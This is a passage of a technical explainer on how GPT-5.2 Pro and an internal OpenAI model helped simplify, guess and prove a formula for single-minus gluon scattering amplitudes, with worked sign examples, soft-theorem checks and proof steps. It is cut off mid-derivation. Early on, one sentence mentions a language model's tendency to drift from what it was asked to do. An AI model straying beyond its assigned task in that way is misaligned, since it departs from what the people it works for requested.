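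How the region came up is the hardest thing to reconstruct. When a host asked whether the model had put that together itself, Lupsasca said that it had, as far as he knew, and also that the physicists and the model had exchanged a lot. Krys, in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, guesses that the physicists gave it little more than a request to look for special momenta that would simplify the formulas. Krys wrote a doctoral thesis on this kind of amplitude, but bases the guess on the transcript of a later project.

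Choosing a region is the least routine step. 4gravitons would not expect a student to do it, since students don't know whether a result that covers only some of the momenta is worth publishing. A language model might do it because it tends to drift from what it was asked to do, which is a bad reason. A better reason is that a formula for one region often leads to formulas for the others.

### The region R₁

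Half-collinear gluons differ only in their λ̃'s, which we can draw as arrows from the origin of a plane. The arrows add up to zero, so they can't all lie on the same side of any line through the origin.

The momenta are in R₁, the most lopsided case, if some line through the origin has arrow 1 on one side and all the other arrows on the other. It is enough to check that arrows 2 to n fit on one side of a line through the origin, because arrow 1 is minus their sum and so lies on the opposite side.

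We can rotate the plane until this line is vertical and arrow 1 points left, because rotating all the arrows together doesn't change any of the brackets. We can then write each λ̃ as ω(1, z̃), where ω is its first entry and z̃ is its slope. In R₁, ω is negative for gluon 1 and positive for all the others. Physically, this means that incoming gluon 1 decays into n − 1 outgoing gluons.

Observers in ordinary spacetime agree on which particles have positive energy, but in Klein space, which has two time dimensions, a change of frame can turn a positive ω into a negative one. Whether a gluon is incoming can depend on the frame, so Guevara and colleagues require only that gluon 1 be incoming and the rest outgoing in at least one frame. This condition doesn't depend on the observer.

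In terms of ω and z̃, the square bracket is

[ij] = ωᵢ ωⱼ (z̃ᵢ − z̃ⱼ).

For two outgoing gluons the ω's are positive, so the sign of their bracket depends on which gluon has the larger slope. For example, sg₂₃ is +1 if z̃₂ is larger than z̃₃. Because ω₁ is negative, the sign is reversed for brackets with gluon 1, so sg₁₂ is +1 if z̃₂ is larger than z̃₁.

This makes the signs much easier to handle. If z̃₂ is larger than z̃₃ and z̃₃ is larger than z̃₄, then z̃₂ is larger than z̃₄, so the signs between outgoing gluons rank them. Outside R₁, the signs can form a cycle. For example, three arrows that point 120 degrees apart can have [23], [34] and [42] all negative, which is impossible in a ranking.

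The other useful fact concerns gluon 1. Momentum conservation gives

z̃₁ = (ω₂z̃₂ + … + ωₙz̃ₙ) / (ω₂ + … + ωₙ),

so the slope of gluon 1 is a weighted average of the other slopes, with positive weights. An average can't be smaller than all the numbers that go into it, or larger than all of them. The outgoing slopes therefore can't all be on the same side of z̃₁.

R₁ is a large part of the half-collinear regime for the cases that the physicists had computed, but a small part when there are many gluons. If we pick the directions of arrows 2 to n independently and at random, and let momentum conservation determine arrow 1, the chance of landing in R₁ is (n − 1)/2ⁿ⁻². That is 100% for three gluons, 75% for four, 50% for five, about 31% for six and less than 4% for ten.

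### The short formulas

In R₁, the four formulas become

A₁₂₃ = ½ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)

A₁₂₃₄ = ¼ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁)

A₁₂₃₄₅ = ⅛ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃)(sg₄₅ + sg₅₁)

A₁₂₃₄₅₆ = ¹⁄₁₆ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃)(sg₄₅ + sg₁,₂₃₄)(sg₅₆ + sg₆₁)

Each pair of parentheses contains the sum of two signs, which is 2 or −2 if they agree and 0 if they disagree. The fraction in front cancels the 2's, so the stripped amplitude is +1 or −1 if the signs agree in every pair, and 0 otherwise.

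| Gluons | Terms in the long formula | Different signs in it | Factors in the short formula | Different signs in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 32 | 20 | 4 | 8 |

For three gluons, the "short" formula is longer than the original. The brackets [12] and [23] are equal in this case, so the formula just writes sg₁₂ as the average of two equal signs. The four-gluon formula doesn't get shorter either, because the product has four terms when multiplied out, while the original has two. The formulas only get shorter starting at five gluons, the case the physicists tried first. OpenAI credits GPT-5.2 Pro with all four short forms, though Lupsasca's account describes only the last two. Rewriting the first two makes all four formulas look alike, which made it possible to guess the formula for any number of gluons.

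### Four gluons by hand

Once one knows the answer, the four-gluon case takes only a few lines. The long formula is

½ (sg₁₂ sg₃₄ + sg₂₃ sg₄₁).

If we multiply out the short formula and subtract it from the long one, the difference is

−¼ (sg₁₂ − sg₂₃)(sg₄₁ − sg₃₄).

The two formulas therefore agree exactly when

(sg₁₂ − sg₂₃)(sg₄₁ − sg₃₄) = 0,

which means that sg₁₂ equals sg₂₃, or sg₄₁ equals sg₃₄, or both.

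To see that this always holds in R₁, suppose it fails. In R₁, sg₁₂ is the sign of z̃₂ − z̃₁ and sg₂₃ is the sign of z̃₂ − z̃₃. If they differ, z̃₂ lies between z̃₁ and z̃₃. Similarly, sg₄₁ is the sign of z̃₁ − z̃₄ and sg₃₄ is the sign of z̃₃ − z̃₄. If these differ, z̃₄ also lies between z̃₁ and z̃₃. Then z̃₂, z̃₃ and z̃₄ are all on the same side of z̃₁, which is impossible because z̃₁ is their weighted average.

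We can also compare the two formulas case by case. Four signs have sixteen possible patterns, and the formulas agree for twelve of them. In the other four, the long formula gives +1 or −1 and the short one gives 0. Those four patterns cannot occur in R₁, by the argument about averages.

For an example with numbers, let gluons 2, 3 and 4 have the λ̃'s

(1, 0), (w, 2w) and (1, 1),

where w is positive. Their slopes are 0, 2 and 1. Momentum conservation makes λ̃₁ equal to (−2 − w, −1 − 2w), and the brackets are

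[12] = −1 − 2w, [23] = −2w, [34] = w, [41] = w − 1.

The first three never change sign, but the last is negative for w below 1 and positive for w above 1. When w is below 1, the short formula gives ¼ × (−2) × 0 = 0, and the long one gives ½ (−1 + 1) = 0. When w is above 1, they give ¼ × (−2) × 2 = −1 and ½ (−1 − 1) = −1.

Increasing w only makes arrow 3 longer, without changing the direction of any outgoing arrow. This raises the average slope z̃₁, and the amplitude jumps from 0 to −1 when z̃₁ passes z̃₄, at w = 1.

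### Five gluons

Lupsasca said that in hindsight one can rederive the five-gluon simplification, but that it takes a while to see where it comes from. One way is to start by rotating the labels in the eight-term formula, so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and so on, with 5 becoming 1. The stripped amplitude doesn't change under this rotation, but the formula does:

A₁₂₃₄₅ = ¼ [ sg₁₂ (sg₄₅ sg₃,₄₅ + sg₃₄ sg₃₄,₅ − sg₃,₄₅ sg₃₄,₅)
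 + sg₅₁ (sg₃₄ sg₂,₃₄ + sg₂₃ sg₂₃,₄ − sg₂,₃₄ sg₂₃,₄)
 + sg₂₃,₄₅ (sg₁₂ sg₅₁ + sg₂₃ sg₄₅) ]

The rotation helps because the first two sets of parentheses now contain only outgoing gluons, whose signs follow the order of their slopes. The second set involves gluons 2, 3 and 4. If their slopes steadily rise or fall, all the signs in the set are equal, and it comes to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If z̃₃ is instead the largest or smallest of the three slopes, sg₂₃ and sg₃₄ are opposite, and the set comes to −1 for all possible values of the other two signs. So the set equals sg₂₃ sg₃₄. By the same argument, the first set equals sg₃₄ sg₄₅.

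Momentum conservation also turns sg₂₃,₄₅ into sg₁,₂₃. That leaves four terms:

A₁₂₃₄₅ = ¼ [ sg₃₄ (sg₁₂ sg₄₅ + sg₂₃ sg₅₁) + sg₁,₂₃ (sg₁₂ sg₅₁ + sg₂₃ sg₄₅) ]

Subtracting the short formula from this gives

⅛ (sg₁₂ − sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ − sg₁,₂₃)(sg₄₅ − sg₅₁),

which has the same structure as the difference for four gluons. It can be non-zero only if the signs disagree in all three pairs.

Suppose all three pairs disagree, and z̃₂ is larger than z̃₁. Because the first pair disagrees, z̃₃ is larger than z̃₂. The combined slope of gluons 2 and 3 is then also larger than z̃₁, so sg₁,₂₃ is +1. Because the second pair disagrees, sg₃₄ is −1, so z̃₄ is larger than z̃₃. Because the third pair disagrees, z̃₅ lies between z̃₁ and z̃₄. All four outgoing slopes are then larger than their average, z̃₁, which is impossible. If z̃₂ is smaller than z̃₁, the same argument works with every inequality reversed.

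As a check, take the λ̃'s

(−4, −5.5), (1, 0), (1, 3), (1, 1) and (1, 1.5)

for gluons 1 to 5. They add up to zero, and a vertical line separates the first from the rest. The brackets are:

| Bracket | Value | Bracket | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| [12] | −5.5 | [1, 23] | 1 |
| [23] | −3 | [12, 3] | 3.5 |
| [34] | 2 | [2, 34] | −4 |
| [45] | −0.5 | [23, 4] | 1 |
| [51] | −0.5 | [12, 34] | 1 |

In the original eight-term formula, before the rotation, the terms come to

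+1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 4,

and the factor of ¼ makes the stripped amplitude 1. The short formula needs only six of the ten signs and gives ⅛ × (−2) × 2 × (−2) = 1.

### Outside R₁

The short formulas can fail if the momenta are not in R₁. Take four gluons with the λ̃'s

(1, 0), (0, −1), (1, 0.5) and (−2, 0.5).

These add up to zero, but arrows 2, 3 and 4 point too far apart to fit on one side of a line. The brackets are [12] = 1, [23] = −1, [34] = −1.5 and [41] = 0.5. The long formula gives ½ (−1 − 1) = −1, which is correct because that formula holds throughout the half-collinear regime. The short formula gives 0 because the signs differ in both pairs.

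We can still get −1 from a product here. A slightly tilted horizontal line has arrow 2 on one side and the other three on the other, so these momenta belong to a region R₂ in which gluon 2 plays the part of gluon 1. Rotating the labels in the short formula gives

¼ (sg₂₃ + sg₃₄)(sg₄₁ + sg₁₂) = ¼ × (−2) × 2 = −1.

For four gluons this trick always works, because a line separates one of the arrows from the other three unless the arrows are on a wall between chambers.

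With five gluons it can fail. Consider the λ̃'s

(3, 0), (−2.5, 2), (1, −3), (1, 3) and (−2.5, −2).

These arrows point roughly to the tips of a five-pointed star, numbered in the order a pen reaches them when drawing the star in one stroke. Every line through the origin that avoids the arrows has two on one side and three on the other, so no single gluon can serve as gluon 1. All five brackets of neighbouring gluons are negative, and all five brackets that involve sums are positive. Each of the eight terms in the long formula is therefore +1, and the stripped amplitude is 8/4 = 2. A product like those in the short formulas cannot equal 2, because each factor, with its share of the fraction in front, is +1, −1 or 0. The simplification therefore depends on the assumption about the region.

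### Why a "simplify" command is not enough

When the result came out, some people said that software such as Mathematica could have done this step. 4gravitons agrees, but adds that it would take a bit more thought than just running the built-in Simplify command, as the examples above show.

Without further instructions, a simplifier has to return an expression that equals the original for all momenta. The short formulas don't, so it can't return them unless someone tells it to assume R₁, and that person must already suspect that R₁ is the right place to look.

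Even with the assumption, the program would need to know how the signs are related. If it treats sg₁₂, sg₂₃, sg₃₄ and sg₄₁ as four independent symbols, it can't factor sg₁₂ sg₃₄ + sg₂₃ sg₄₁ at all. To reach the product, it has to add

¼ (sg₁₂ − sg₂₃)(sg₄₁ − sg₃₄),

which is zero in R₁ for a reason that has to do with averages and can't be read off the symbols. This step also takes the expression from two terms to four before it factors. Simplifiers usually compare the versions they find and keep the shortest, so one that did come across the four-term version might well throw it away. For five gluons, the derivation above also relies on rotating the labels first, which doesn't remove a single term.

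Krys describes the same difficulty from experience. Automating such manipulations requires a strong sense of which to apply, in what order, and how to collect and factor the terms. A wrong choice leads back to the start or to a useless expression. 4gravitons expects most students would work it out, perhaps after a couple of weeks of flailing on a first attempt.

The model probably didn't do all the algebra in its written reasoning. 4gravitons suspects that it used SymPy, a free algebra library for Python, which would fit Lupsasca's recollection of a Python program. He compared what it did to running a computer algebra system, except that the model had decided on its own to do so. If the program went through the sign patterns case by case, it avoided most of the trouble with symbolic simplification. Such a program only has to compute the sum and the product for each allowed pattern and compare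 the numbers, without a rule for deriving the product from the sum. A person or the model still has to come up with a product to test.

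## How did it get from four cases to a formula for any number of gluons?

Once GPT-5.2 Pro had reduced the six-gluon formula to a product of four factors, the physicists asked it to guess the formula for any number of gluons. Its answer became equation 39 of the preprint, which holds in the region R₁:

A₁₂…ₙ = (1/2ⁿ⁻²) × product over m from 2 to n − 1 of (sgₘ,ₘ₊₁ + sg₁,₂…ₘ)

The first sign in each factor comes from the bracket of two neighbouring gluons, m and m + 1. The second comes from the bracket of λ̃₁ with the sum of the λ̃'s of gluons 2 to m.

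Little is known about how the model arrived at the general formula. On the Latent Space podcast, Lupsasca said that it took several exchanges and that the model could not prove the formula. He said he could imagine using algebra software to simplify the amplitude for a particular number of gluons, but he wouldn't know how to make a computer handle the general case.

### One rule for all four cases

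The four short formulas don't quite look like examples of a single rule, because the last factor seems special. In the five-gluon formula, for example, the last factor contains sg₅₁, while the one before it contains sg₁,₂₃, the sign of a bracket with a sum.

Momentum conservation removes this difference. All the λ̃'s add up to zero, so the sum of those of gluons 2 to n − 1 is −λ̃₁ − λ̃ₙ. The bracket of λ̃₁ with this sum is

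[1, 2…(n−1)] = −[11] − [1n] = [n1],

because [11] is zero and swapping two gluons flips the sign. We can therefore replace sgₙ₁ by sg₁,₂…₍ₙ₋₁₎ in the last factor. The four formulas become

A₁₂₃ = ½ (sg₂₃ + sg₁,₂)

A₁₂₃₄ = ¼ (sg₂₃ + sg₁,₂)(sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃)

A₁₂₃₄₅ = ⅛ (sg₂₃ + sg₁,₂)(sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃)(sg₄₅ + sg₁,₂₃₄)

A₁₂₃₄₅₆ = ¹⁄₁₆ (sg₂₃ + sg₁,₂)(sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃)(sg₄₅ + sg₁,₂₃₄)(sg₅₆ + sg₁,₂₃₄₅)

where sg₁,₂ is just another way to write sg₁₂. Each line repeats the one above it, halves the fraction in front, and adds one factor. Equation 39 is the guess that this goes on forever.

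For seven gluons, which nobody had worked out, it gives

A₁₂₃₄₅₆₇ = ¹⁄₃₂ (sg₂₃ + sg₁₂)(sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃)(sg₄₅ + sg₁,₂₃₄)(sg₅₆ + sg₁,₂₃₄₅)(sg₆₇ + sg₇₁).

This has ten signs, so one can evaluate it by hand in a few minutes. Take the λ̃'s

(−6, 0), (1, 6), (1, −9), (1, 5), (1, −4), (1, −2) and (1, 4)

for gluons 1 to 7. They add up to zero, and only the first has a negative first entry, so these momenta are in R₁.

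| m | [m, m+1] | [1, 2…m] | Half of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 36 | +1 |
| 3 | −14 | −18 | −1 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | +1 |
| 5 | −2 | −12 | −1 |
| 6 | −6 | −24 | −1 |

The product of the last column is −1, which is the stripped amplitude.

Lupsasca described the formula's growth as linear, with the number of terms doubling when the number of particles doubles. The formula for n gluons has exactly n − 2 factors, so there are four for six gluons and ten for twelve.

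### What the factors mean

As in the four short formulas, half of each factor is +1, −1 or 0, so the amplitude is also +1, −1 or 0 for any number of gluons. Guevara and colleagues call it "a signed product of n-2 projection operators", meaning that each factor either contributes a sign or makes the amplitude zero. The product also shows which brackets must pass through zero for the amplitude to change. *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* restates the formula and interprets its values the same way.

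The slopes z̃ determine the signs in each factor. The first sign is plus if the slope falls from gluon m to gluon m + 1, and the second is plus if the weighted average of the slopes of gluons 2 to m is above z̃₁.

So we can go through the outgoing gluons in order and keep a running average of their slopes. When the average is above z̃₁, the next slope has to be lower than the one before it, and when the average is below z̃₁, the next slope has to be higher. A single step in the wrong direction makes the amplitude zero. Otherwise, the amplitude is +1 if the number of upward steps is even and −1 if it is odd.

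In the seven-gluon example, z̃₁ is 0 and the outgoing slopes are 6, −9, 5, −4, −2 and 4. All the steps go the right way, and three of them are upward, which again gives −1. If we swap the λ̃'s of gluons 4 and 5, the slopes become 6, −9, −4, 5, −2 and 4. The average of the first four is −0.5, so the next slope should be higher than 5. It is −2, which makes the amplitude zero.

### Why four cases are not enough

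A rule that works for the first few cases can fail for the next one. For example, if every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the lines divide the circle into regions. With one to five points, the maximum number of regions is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, doubling each time, but with six points it is 31 rather than 32.

A pattern found in the cases of three to six gluons could have failed at seven. The recursion cuts an ordered list of n − 1 gluons into blocks, and any cutting with a block of two contributes nothing. For up to six gluons, the list has at most five entries, so a cutting that contributes can have at most one block of more than one gluon. For seven gluons, the list has six entries and can split into two blocks of three. The first four cases contain no such pair, so we can't work out its contribution from them.

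"How sensible is this guess?" Guevara and colleagues ask right after stating the formula. They answer by checking it against properties that any correct tree amplitude must have. (In the preprint these tests come before the proof. In OpenAI's account, the physicists checked the formula against the recursion and the soft theorem only after the internal model had proved it.)

### The soft theorem

If the energy of one gluon goes to zero, physicists call the gluon soft. Weinberg's soft theorem, named after Steven Weinberg, relates the amplitude in this limit to the amplitude without the soft gluon. For the last gluon in a single-minus amplitude, it requires

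A₁₂…ₙ → ½ (sgₙ₋₁,ₙ + sgₙ₁) × A₁₂…₍ₙ₋₁₎.

Equation 39 satisfies this. Multiplying its last factor by one factor of ½ from the fraction in front gives ½ (sgₙ₋₁,ₙ + sgₙ₁). The remaining factors don't involve gluon n, and their product is the formula for n − 1 gluons.

For example, the five-gluon λ̃'s

(−4, −5.5), (1, 0), (1, 3), (1, 1) and (1, 1.5)

gave a stripped amplitude of 1. If we shrink the last one to zero and let momentum conservation adjust the first, none of the signs in the formula changes on the way. Both signs in the last factor are minus, so the soft factor is −1. The remaining four gluons have the λ̃'s (−3, −4), (1, 0), (1, 3) and (1, 1), and their amplitude is ¼ × (−2) × 2 = −1. The product is 1, as it should be.

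This test alone would not have been enough to settle the formula. Suppose that someone had seen only the three- and four-gluon formulas and extended them to

⅛ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁)(sg₄₅ + sg₅₁).

This keeps the four-gluon formula intact and multiplies it by the right soft factor, so it passes the test for gluon 5. But it is wrong. For the λ̃'s

(−4, 0), (1, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, −3.5),

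all ten signs in the long five-gluon formula are plus, and the correct amplitude is 1. The rival formula gives 0, because sg₃₄ is plus and sg₄₁ is minus.

We can catch this mistake by applying the soft theorem to gluon 4 instead. As gluon 4 becomes soft, the rival stays at 0, while the theorem requires 1.

Guevara and colleagues write that equation 39 satisfies the theorem for every gluon except the first, though showing this takes "some more work". It is immediate for gluon 2, whose soft factor is the first factor of the product. For a gluon k in the middle, two factors are involved. Call its signs with its neighbours a = sgₖ₋₁,ₖ and b = sgₖ,ₖ₊₁. In the soft limit, adding λ̃ₖ to a sum makes no difference, so both factors have the same second sign, s. Their contribution is

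¼ (a + s)(b + s),

and the theorem says that this must equal

½ (a + b) × ½ (sgₖ₋₁,ₖ₊₁ + s).

If a and b differ, both expressions are zero. If they are equal, the slopes of the three neighbouring gluons steadily fall or rise, so sgₖ₋₁,ₖ₊₁ also equals a. Both expressions are then 1 if s equals a, and 0 otherwise.

Gluon 1 is an exception because it can't become soft on its own in R₁. Its λ̃ is minus the sum of the other gluons' λ̃s, whose first entries are all positive, so it can shrink to zero only if all the others do.

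### Changing the order of the gluons

The other tests compare amplitudes for different orderings of the same gluons. One of them, U(1) decoupling, is the photon test that the long four-gluon formula passed: the amplitudes for all the photon's positions must add up to zero. (U(1) is the mathematical name of the symmetry behind electromagnetism.)

For four particles with the λ̃'s (−4, −5), (1, 0), (2, 4) and (1, 1), let particle 1 be the photon. We then need the brackets

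[12] = −5, [13] = 6, [14] = −1, [23] = −4, [24] = −1 and [34] = 2.

The short formula, with the labels rearranged for each ordering, gives

A₁₂₃₄ = ¼ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁) = ¼ × (−2) × 2 = −1

A₁₃₄₂ = ¼ (sg₁₃ + sg₃₄)(sg₄₂ + sg₂₁) = ¼ × 2 × 2 = +1

A₁₄₂₃ = ¼ (sg₁₄ + sg₄₂)(sg₂₃ + sg₃₁) = ¼ × 0 × (−2) = 0

and the sum is zero. We can use the same formula for all three because R₁ depends only on which way the arrows point, not on the order of the gluons.

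The Kleiss–Kuijf relations are a larger family of this kind. They let one write the amplitudes for all (n − 1)! cyclic orderings in terms of only (n − 2)! of them, or six instead of 24 for five gluons. The example in the preprint is

A₁₂₃₄₅ + A₁₂₃₅₄ + A₁₂₄₃₅ + A₁₄₂₃₅ = 0.

Here gluon 4 takes each of the four possible positions among the others, so this particular relation is also a case of U(1) decoupling. For the five λ̃'s that ruled out the rival formula, the four amplitudes are +1, −1, 0 and 0.

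Reflection symmetry means that reversing the order of the gluons multiplies the amplitude by (−1)ⁿ. This follows from equation 39. Reversing the order changes sgₘ,ₘ₊₁ to sgₘ₊₁,ₘ, which has the opposite sign. It also replaces the sum of the λ̃'s from 2 to m with the sum from m + 1 to n, and by momentum conservation this flips the sign of the bracket with λ̃₁. Each of the n − 2 factors therefore changes sign, which multiplies the amplitude by (−1)ⁿ⁻² = (−1)ⁿ.

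Cyclicity is different because rotating the labels around the circle takes us from R₁, which singles out gluon 1, to another region. The amplitude must stay the same under this rotation, so Guevara and colleagues use cyclicity to extend the formula to the other regions Rₖ, by the same rotation of labels that gave the right answer in R₂. Some momenta belong to two of these regions, so the two formulas must agree there. For example, when the λ̃'s are (−3, −2), (2, −2), (1, 1) and (0, 3), one line can separate arrow 1 from the rest, and another can separate arrow 2 from the rest. All four brackets of neighbouring gluons are negative, and the formulas for R₁ and R₂ both give 1.

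Most of these conditions are weak on their own. A formula that gave zero for every ordering would satisfy cyclicity, reflection, U(1) decoupling and the Kleiss–Kuijf relations. The soft theorem is stronger because it relates each amplitude to the one with one fewer gluon, and so eventually to the known three-gluon amplitude. But it applies only in the limit where a gluon's momentum goes to zero. It can't rule out an extra term that vanishes in every such limit, which is one reason the formula still needed a proof.

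### Was the guess easy?

One of the Latent Space hosts told Lupsasca that even beginning graduate students would see equation 39 as a natural extension of the four short formulas, equations 35 to 38. Lupsasca didn't respond directly, and the conversation moved on to the proof. 4gravitons agrees, calling the guess "pretty easy to do", and invites readers who aren't physicists to try it.

Once the physicists had the six-gluon product, they could almost certainly have guessed the general formula themselves. Going from six gluons to seven means moving the neighbouring pair along by one, adding one more gluon to the sum, and halving the fraction in front. Momentum conservation makes the last factor fit the same rule, but they didn't need to notice this, since they could have written that factor separately.

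The usual reply is that getting to equations 35 to 38 was the hard part. Krys already finds the work impressive at that stage. In its written introduction to the episode, Latent Space says that the results look like natural extensions in retrospect, but that the problem had stumped experts for a year.

The mathematics partly supports the reply. The long formulas don't suggest a product with one new factor per gluon, and such a product can fail outside R₁, so nobody could have found equation 39 by extending those formulas as they stood. This shows that the simplification was harder than the guess, but a good student might still have managed it. The year of failed attempts doesn't measure how hard either step is once someone has thought of R₁.

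Automating even an easy guess can be useful. In comments for OpenAI, Arkani-Hamed called this example especially well suited to modern AI tools and said he hoped for a general-purpose tool that recognizes the patterns behind simple formulas.

The guess also depended on Guevara having carried the calculation by hand as far as six gluons. The three- and four-gluon formulas fit both the right rule and the wrong one. The five-gluon formula rules out the wrong one, but it has only one factor between the first and the last, so it doesn't show how these middle factors change. The six-gluon formula is the first with two of them, (sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃) and (sg₄₅ + sg₁,₂₃₄), and the sum grows by one gluon from one to the next.

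## How was the formula proved?

GPT-5.2 Pro could not prove the formula it had guessed, so the physicists gave the problem to an internal OpenAI model that could work on a single question for hours. That model produced the same formula and a proof. The proof takes three steps if one starts from the physicists' recursion, and the steps mostly involve averages and signs.

### The twelve-hour run

Strominger called the internal model "Super Chat", according to the Harvard Gazette. On Latent Space, Lupsasca said that the group stated the problem as sharply as they could and asked the model for the amplitude for any number of gluons in R₁, where they now knew to look. They didn't give it the formula that GPT-5.2 Pro had guessed. A host asked whether this was a fresh session that had started without "the limiting cases", apparently meaning the short formulas for three to six gluons, and Lupsasca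 said yes. The run took about twelve hours.

OpenAI has released neither the prompt nor the output, so we don't know what else the model had to work with. According to the written introduction to Latent Space's episode, the prompt came "with the context of what they previously learned", while Lupsasca said the model got the problem "from scratch". Both can be true if the context was R₁ and perhaps the recursion, which is where the published proof begins. We also don't know whether anyone stepped in during the twelve hours. Krys infers from OpenAI's wording that the model worked very independently, perhaps with slight nudges to keep going, but finds it hard to tell.

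The group asked the model to find the formula by itself instead of giving it the guessed formula to prove, because Lupsasca thought this would give extra confidence in the answer.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model asked to check a formula approves 90% of correct ones but also 30% of wrong ones, because it sometimes produces a plausible argument with a hidden mistake. Its approval multiplies the odds that the formula is correct by 3. Now suppose a model that has not seen the formula finds the correct one 50% of the time, and if the guessed formula is wrong, arrives at that same wrong formula only 1% of the time. Agreement between its answer and the guess multiplies the odds by 50.

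The 1% figure is too optimistic if both models work from the same clues. The three- and four-gluon formulas fit a wrong rule as well as the right one, so two models extending the same short list of cases could make the same mistake. This was less likely here because the second model didn't have the short formulas. The two attempts still weren't fully independent, since OpenAI describes the internal model as a version of GPT-5.2, and related models may make similar errors. But the agreement mattered only until the physicists had checked the proof, because a correct proof is enough to establish the formula.

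### Step 1: V is zero

In the recursion, V is non-zero only if two brackets have opposite signs at every cut in the list of gluons: the bracket of the two gluons next to the cut, and the bracket of everything to the left with everything to the right. V̄ is non-zero only if the two signs match at every cut. The first step is to show that V is always zero in R₁.

The list has to leave out gluon 1, so that it contains only the outgoing gluons 2 to n, whose ω's are all positive. (The preprint's proof first rotates the labels, which makes sense only for the appendix's version of the recursion, but the list it ends up with is the right one.)

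Take the cut between gluons j and j + 1. Let Ω_L be the sum of the ω's to the left of the cut, and z̃_L the weighted average of the slopes there. Define Ω_R and z̃_R in the same way for the right. The two brackets are

[left, right] = Ω_L Ω_R (z̃_L − z̃_R)

[j, j+1] = ωⱼ ωⱼ₊₁ (z̃ⱼ − z̃ⱼ₊₁).

All the ω's and Ω's are positive, so only the differences between slopes affect the signs. The brackets have the same sign if the slope increases from gluon j to gluon j + 1 and the average is higher on the right of the cut than on the left, or if the slope decreases and the average is lower on the right. V is zero if the brackets have the same sign at even one cut.

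Guevara and colleagues say that such a cut must exist because of a "weighted-variance identity", but they don't write the identity down. Krys, who has a doctorate in the field, could not fully follow this part of the proof. The identity is

sum over gluons of ωᵢ (z̃ᵢ − M)² = sum over cuts of (Ω_L Ω_R / Ω) (z̃_R − z̃_L)(z̃ⱼ₊₁ − z̃ⱼ),

where M is the weighted average of all the slopes in the list and Ω is the sum of all the ω's. The left side is a sum of squares with positive weights, so it is positive unless all the slopes are equal. At least one term on the right must then be positive too. In that term the two differences have the same sign, so V is zero.

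To derive the identity, let D be the sum of ωᵢ(z̃ᵢ − M) over the gluons to the left of a cut. This equals Ω_L(z̃_L − M), and because M is the average of both sides together, it also equals

D = (Ω_L Ω_R / Ω)(z̃_L − z̃_R).

D starts at zero before the first gluon and is zero again after the last. In between, it changes by ωᵢ(z̃ᵢ − M) at gluon i, so the left side of the identity is the sum of z̃ᵢ − M times the change in D at each gluon. Collecting the terms by cut instead of by gluon gives minus the sum of D × (z̃ⱼ₊₁ − z̃ⱼ), which is the right side. (This is summation by parts, the version of integration by parts for sums.)

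An example with three outgoing gluons shows how it works. All their ω's are 1, and their slopes are 0, 5 and 4 in one case and 0, 5 and 1 in another.

| Slopes | Cut | Average on the left | Average on the right | Change in slope at the cut | Term in the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 4 | after 0 | 0 | 4.5 | +5 | 15 |
| 0, 5, 4 | after 5 | 2.5 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 0, 5, 1 | after 0 | 0 | 3 | +5 | 10 |
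| 0, 5, 1 | after 5 | 2.5 | 1 | −4 | 4 |

In the first case, M is 3 and the squares are 9, 4 and 1. In the second, M is 2 and the squares are 4, 9 and 1. The squares add up to 14 in both cases, and so do the terms for the cuts.

V requires all the terms to be negative, which is impossible because their sum is positive. V̄ requires them all to be positive, which happens in the second case but not the first.

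One can also show that V is zero without using the identity. Suppose V is not zero and the first slope is above M. Then the average to the left of the first cut is higher than the average to the right, so the second slope must be higher than the first. Both slopes are then above M, so the left average is also higher at the second cut, and the third slope must be higher still. This continues to the end of the list, so every slope is above M, which is impossible because M is their average. If the first slope is below M, the same argument puts every slope below M, which is also impossible.

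M equals the slope of gluon 1 because momentum is conserved, so this is the argument that proved the short formulas for four and five gluons, extended to any number of gluons.

### Step 2: only one way of cutting is left

The ω of a block is the sum of the ω's of its gluons. This sum is positive for outgoing gluons, so step 1 works for a row of blocks as well as for a row of single gluons.

That makes the preamplitudes vanish. The preamplitude of a block of three or more gluons is minus a sum of terms that each contain a V, and every V is now zero. The preamplitude of a block of two was zero from the start. So any cutting with a block of more than one gluon contributes nothing, and the only one left is 2|3|…|n, where every gluon is on its own. Single gluons have preamplitude 1, which leaves

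A₁₂…ₙ = V̄ − V = V̄.

For six gluons, this removes five of the six cuttings that contribute in general. It also settles the worry about the pairs of three-gluon blocks that first appear at seven gluons. In the earlier seven-gluon example, the outgoing slopes were 6, −9, 5, −4, −2 and 4, with all the ω's equal to 1. At the first cut within the block 234, the slope falls from 6 to −9, and the average slope before and after the cut also falls, from 6 to −2. The preamplitude of this block is therefore zero, so the pair 234|567 contributes nothing.

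Outside R₁ the blocks do matter. Consider again the five momenta that point to the tips of a star, for which the stripped amplitude is 2. If we leave out gluon 5, the list is 1, 2, 3, 4. In the block 123, the brackets to compare are

[12] = −6 with [1, 23] = 3, and [23] = −5.5 with [12, 3] = 3.5.

The signs are opposite at both cuts, so V is (−1) × (−1) = 1 and the preamplitude of the block is −1. The block 234 also has preamplitude −1. The cuttings 123|4 and 1|234 contribute 1 each, and 1|2|3|4 contributes 0 because its signs agree at some cuts and not at others. The whole amplitude of 2 therefore comes from blocks of three, which contribute nothing in R₁.

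### Step 3: from V̄ to equation 39

With each gluon in its own block,

V̄ = product over m from 2 to n − 1 of sgₘ,ₘ₊₁ × Θ( [2…m, (m+1)…n] / [m, m+1] ).

Momentum conservation lets us replace the sum of the λ̃'s from m + 1 to n with −λ̃₁ minus the sum from 2 to m. The bracket of that last sum with itself is zero, so

[2…m, (m+1)…n] = −[2…m, 1] = [1, 2…m].

The rest is a fact about any two non-zero numbers x and y:

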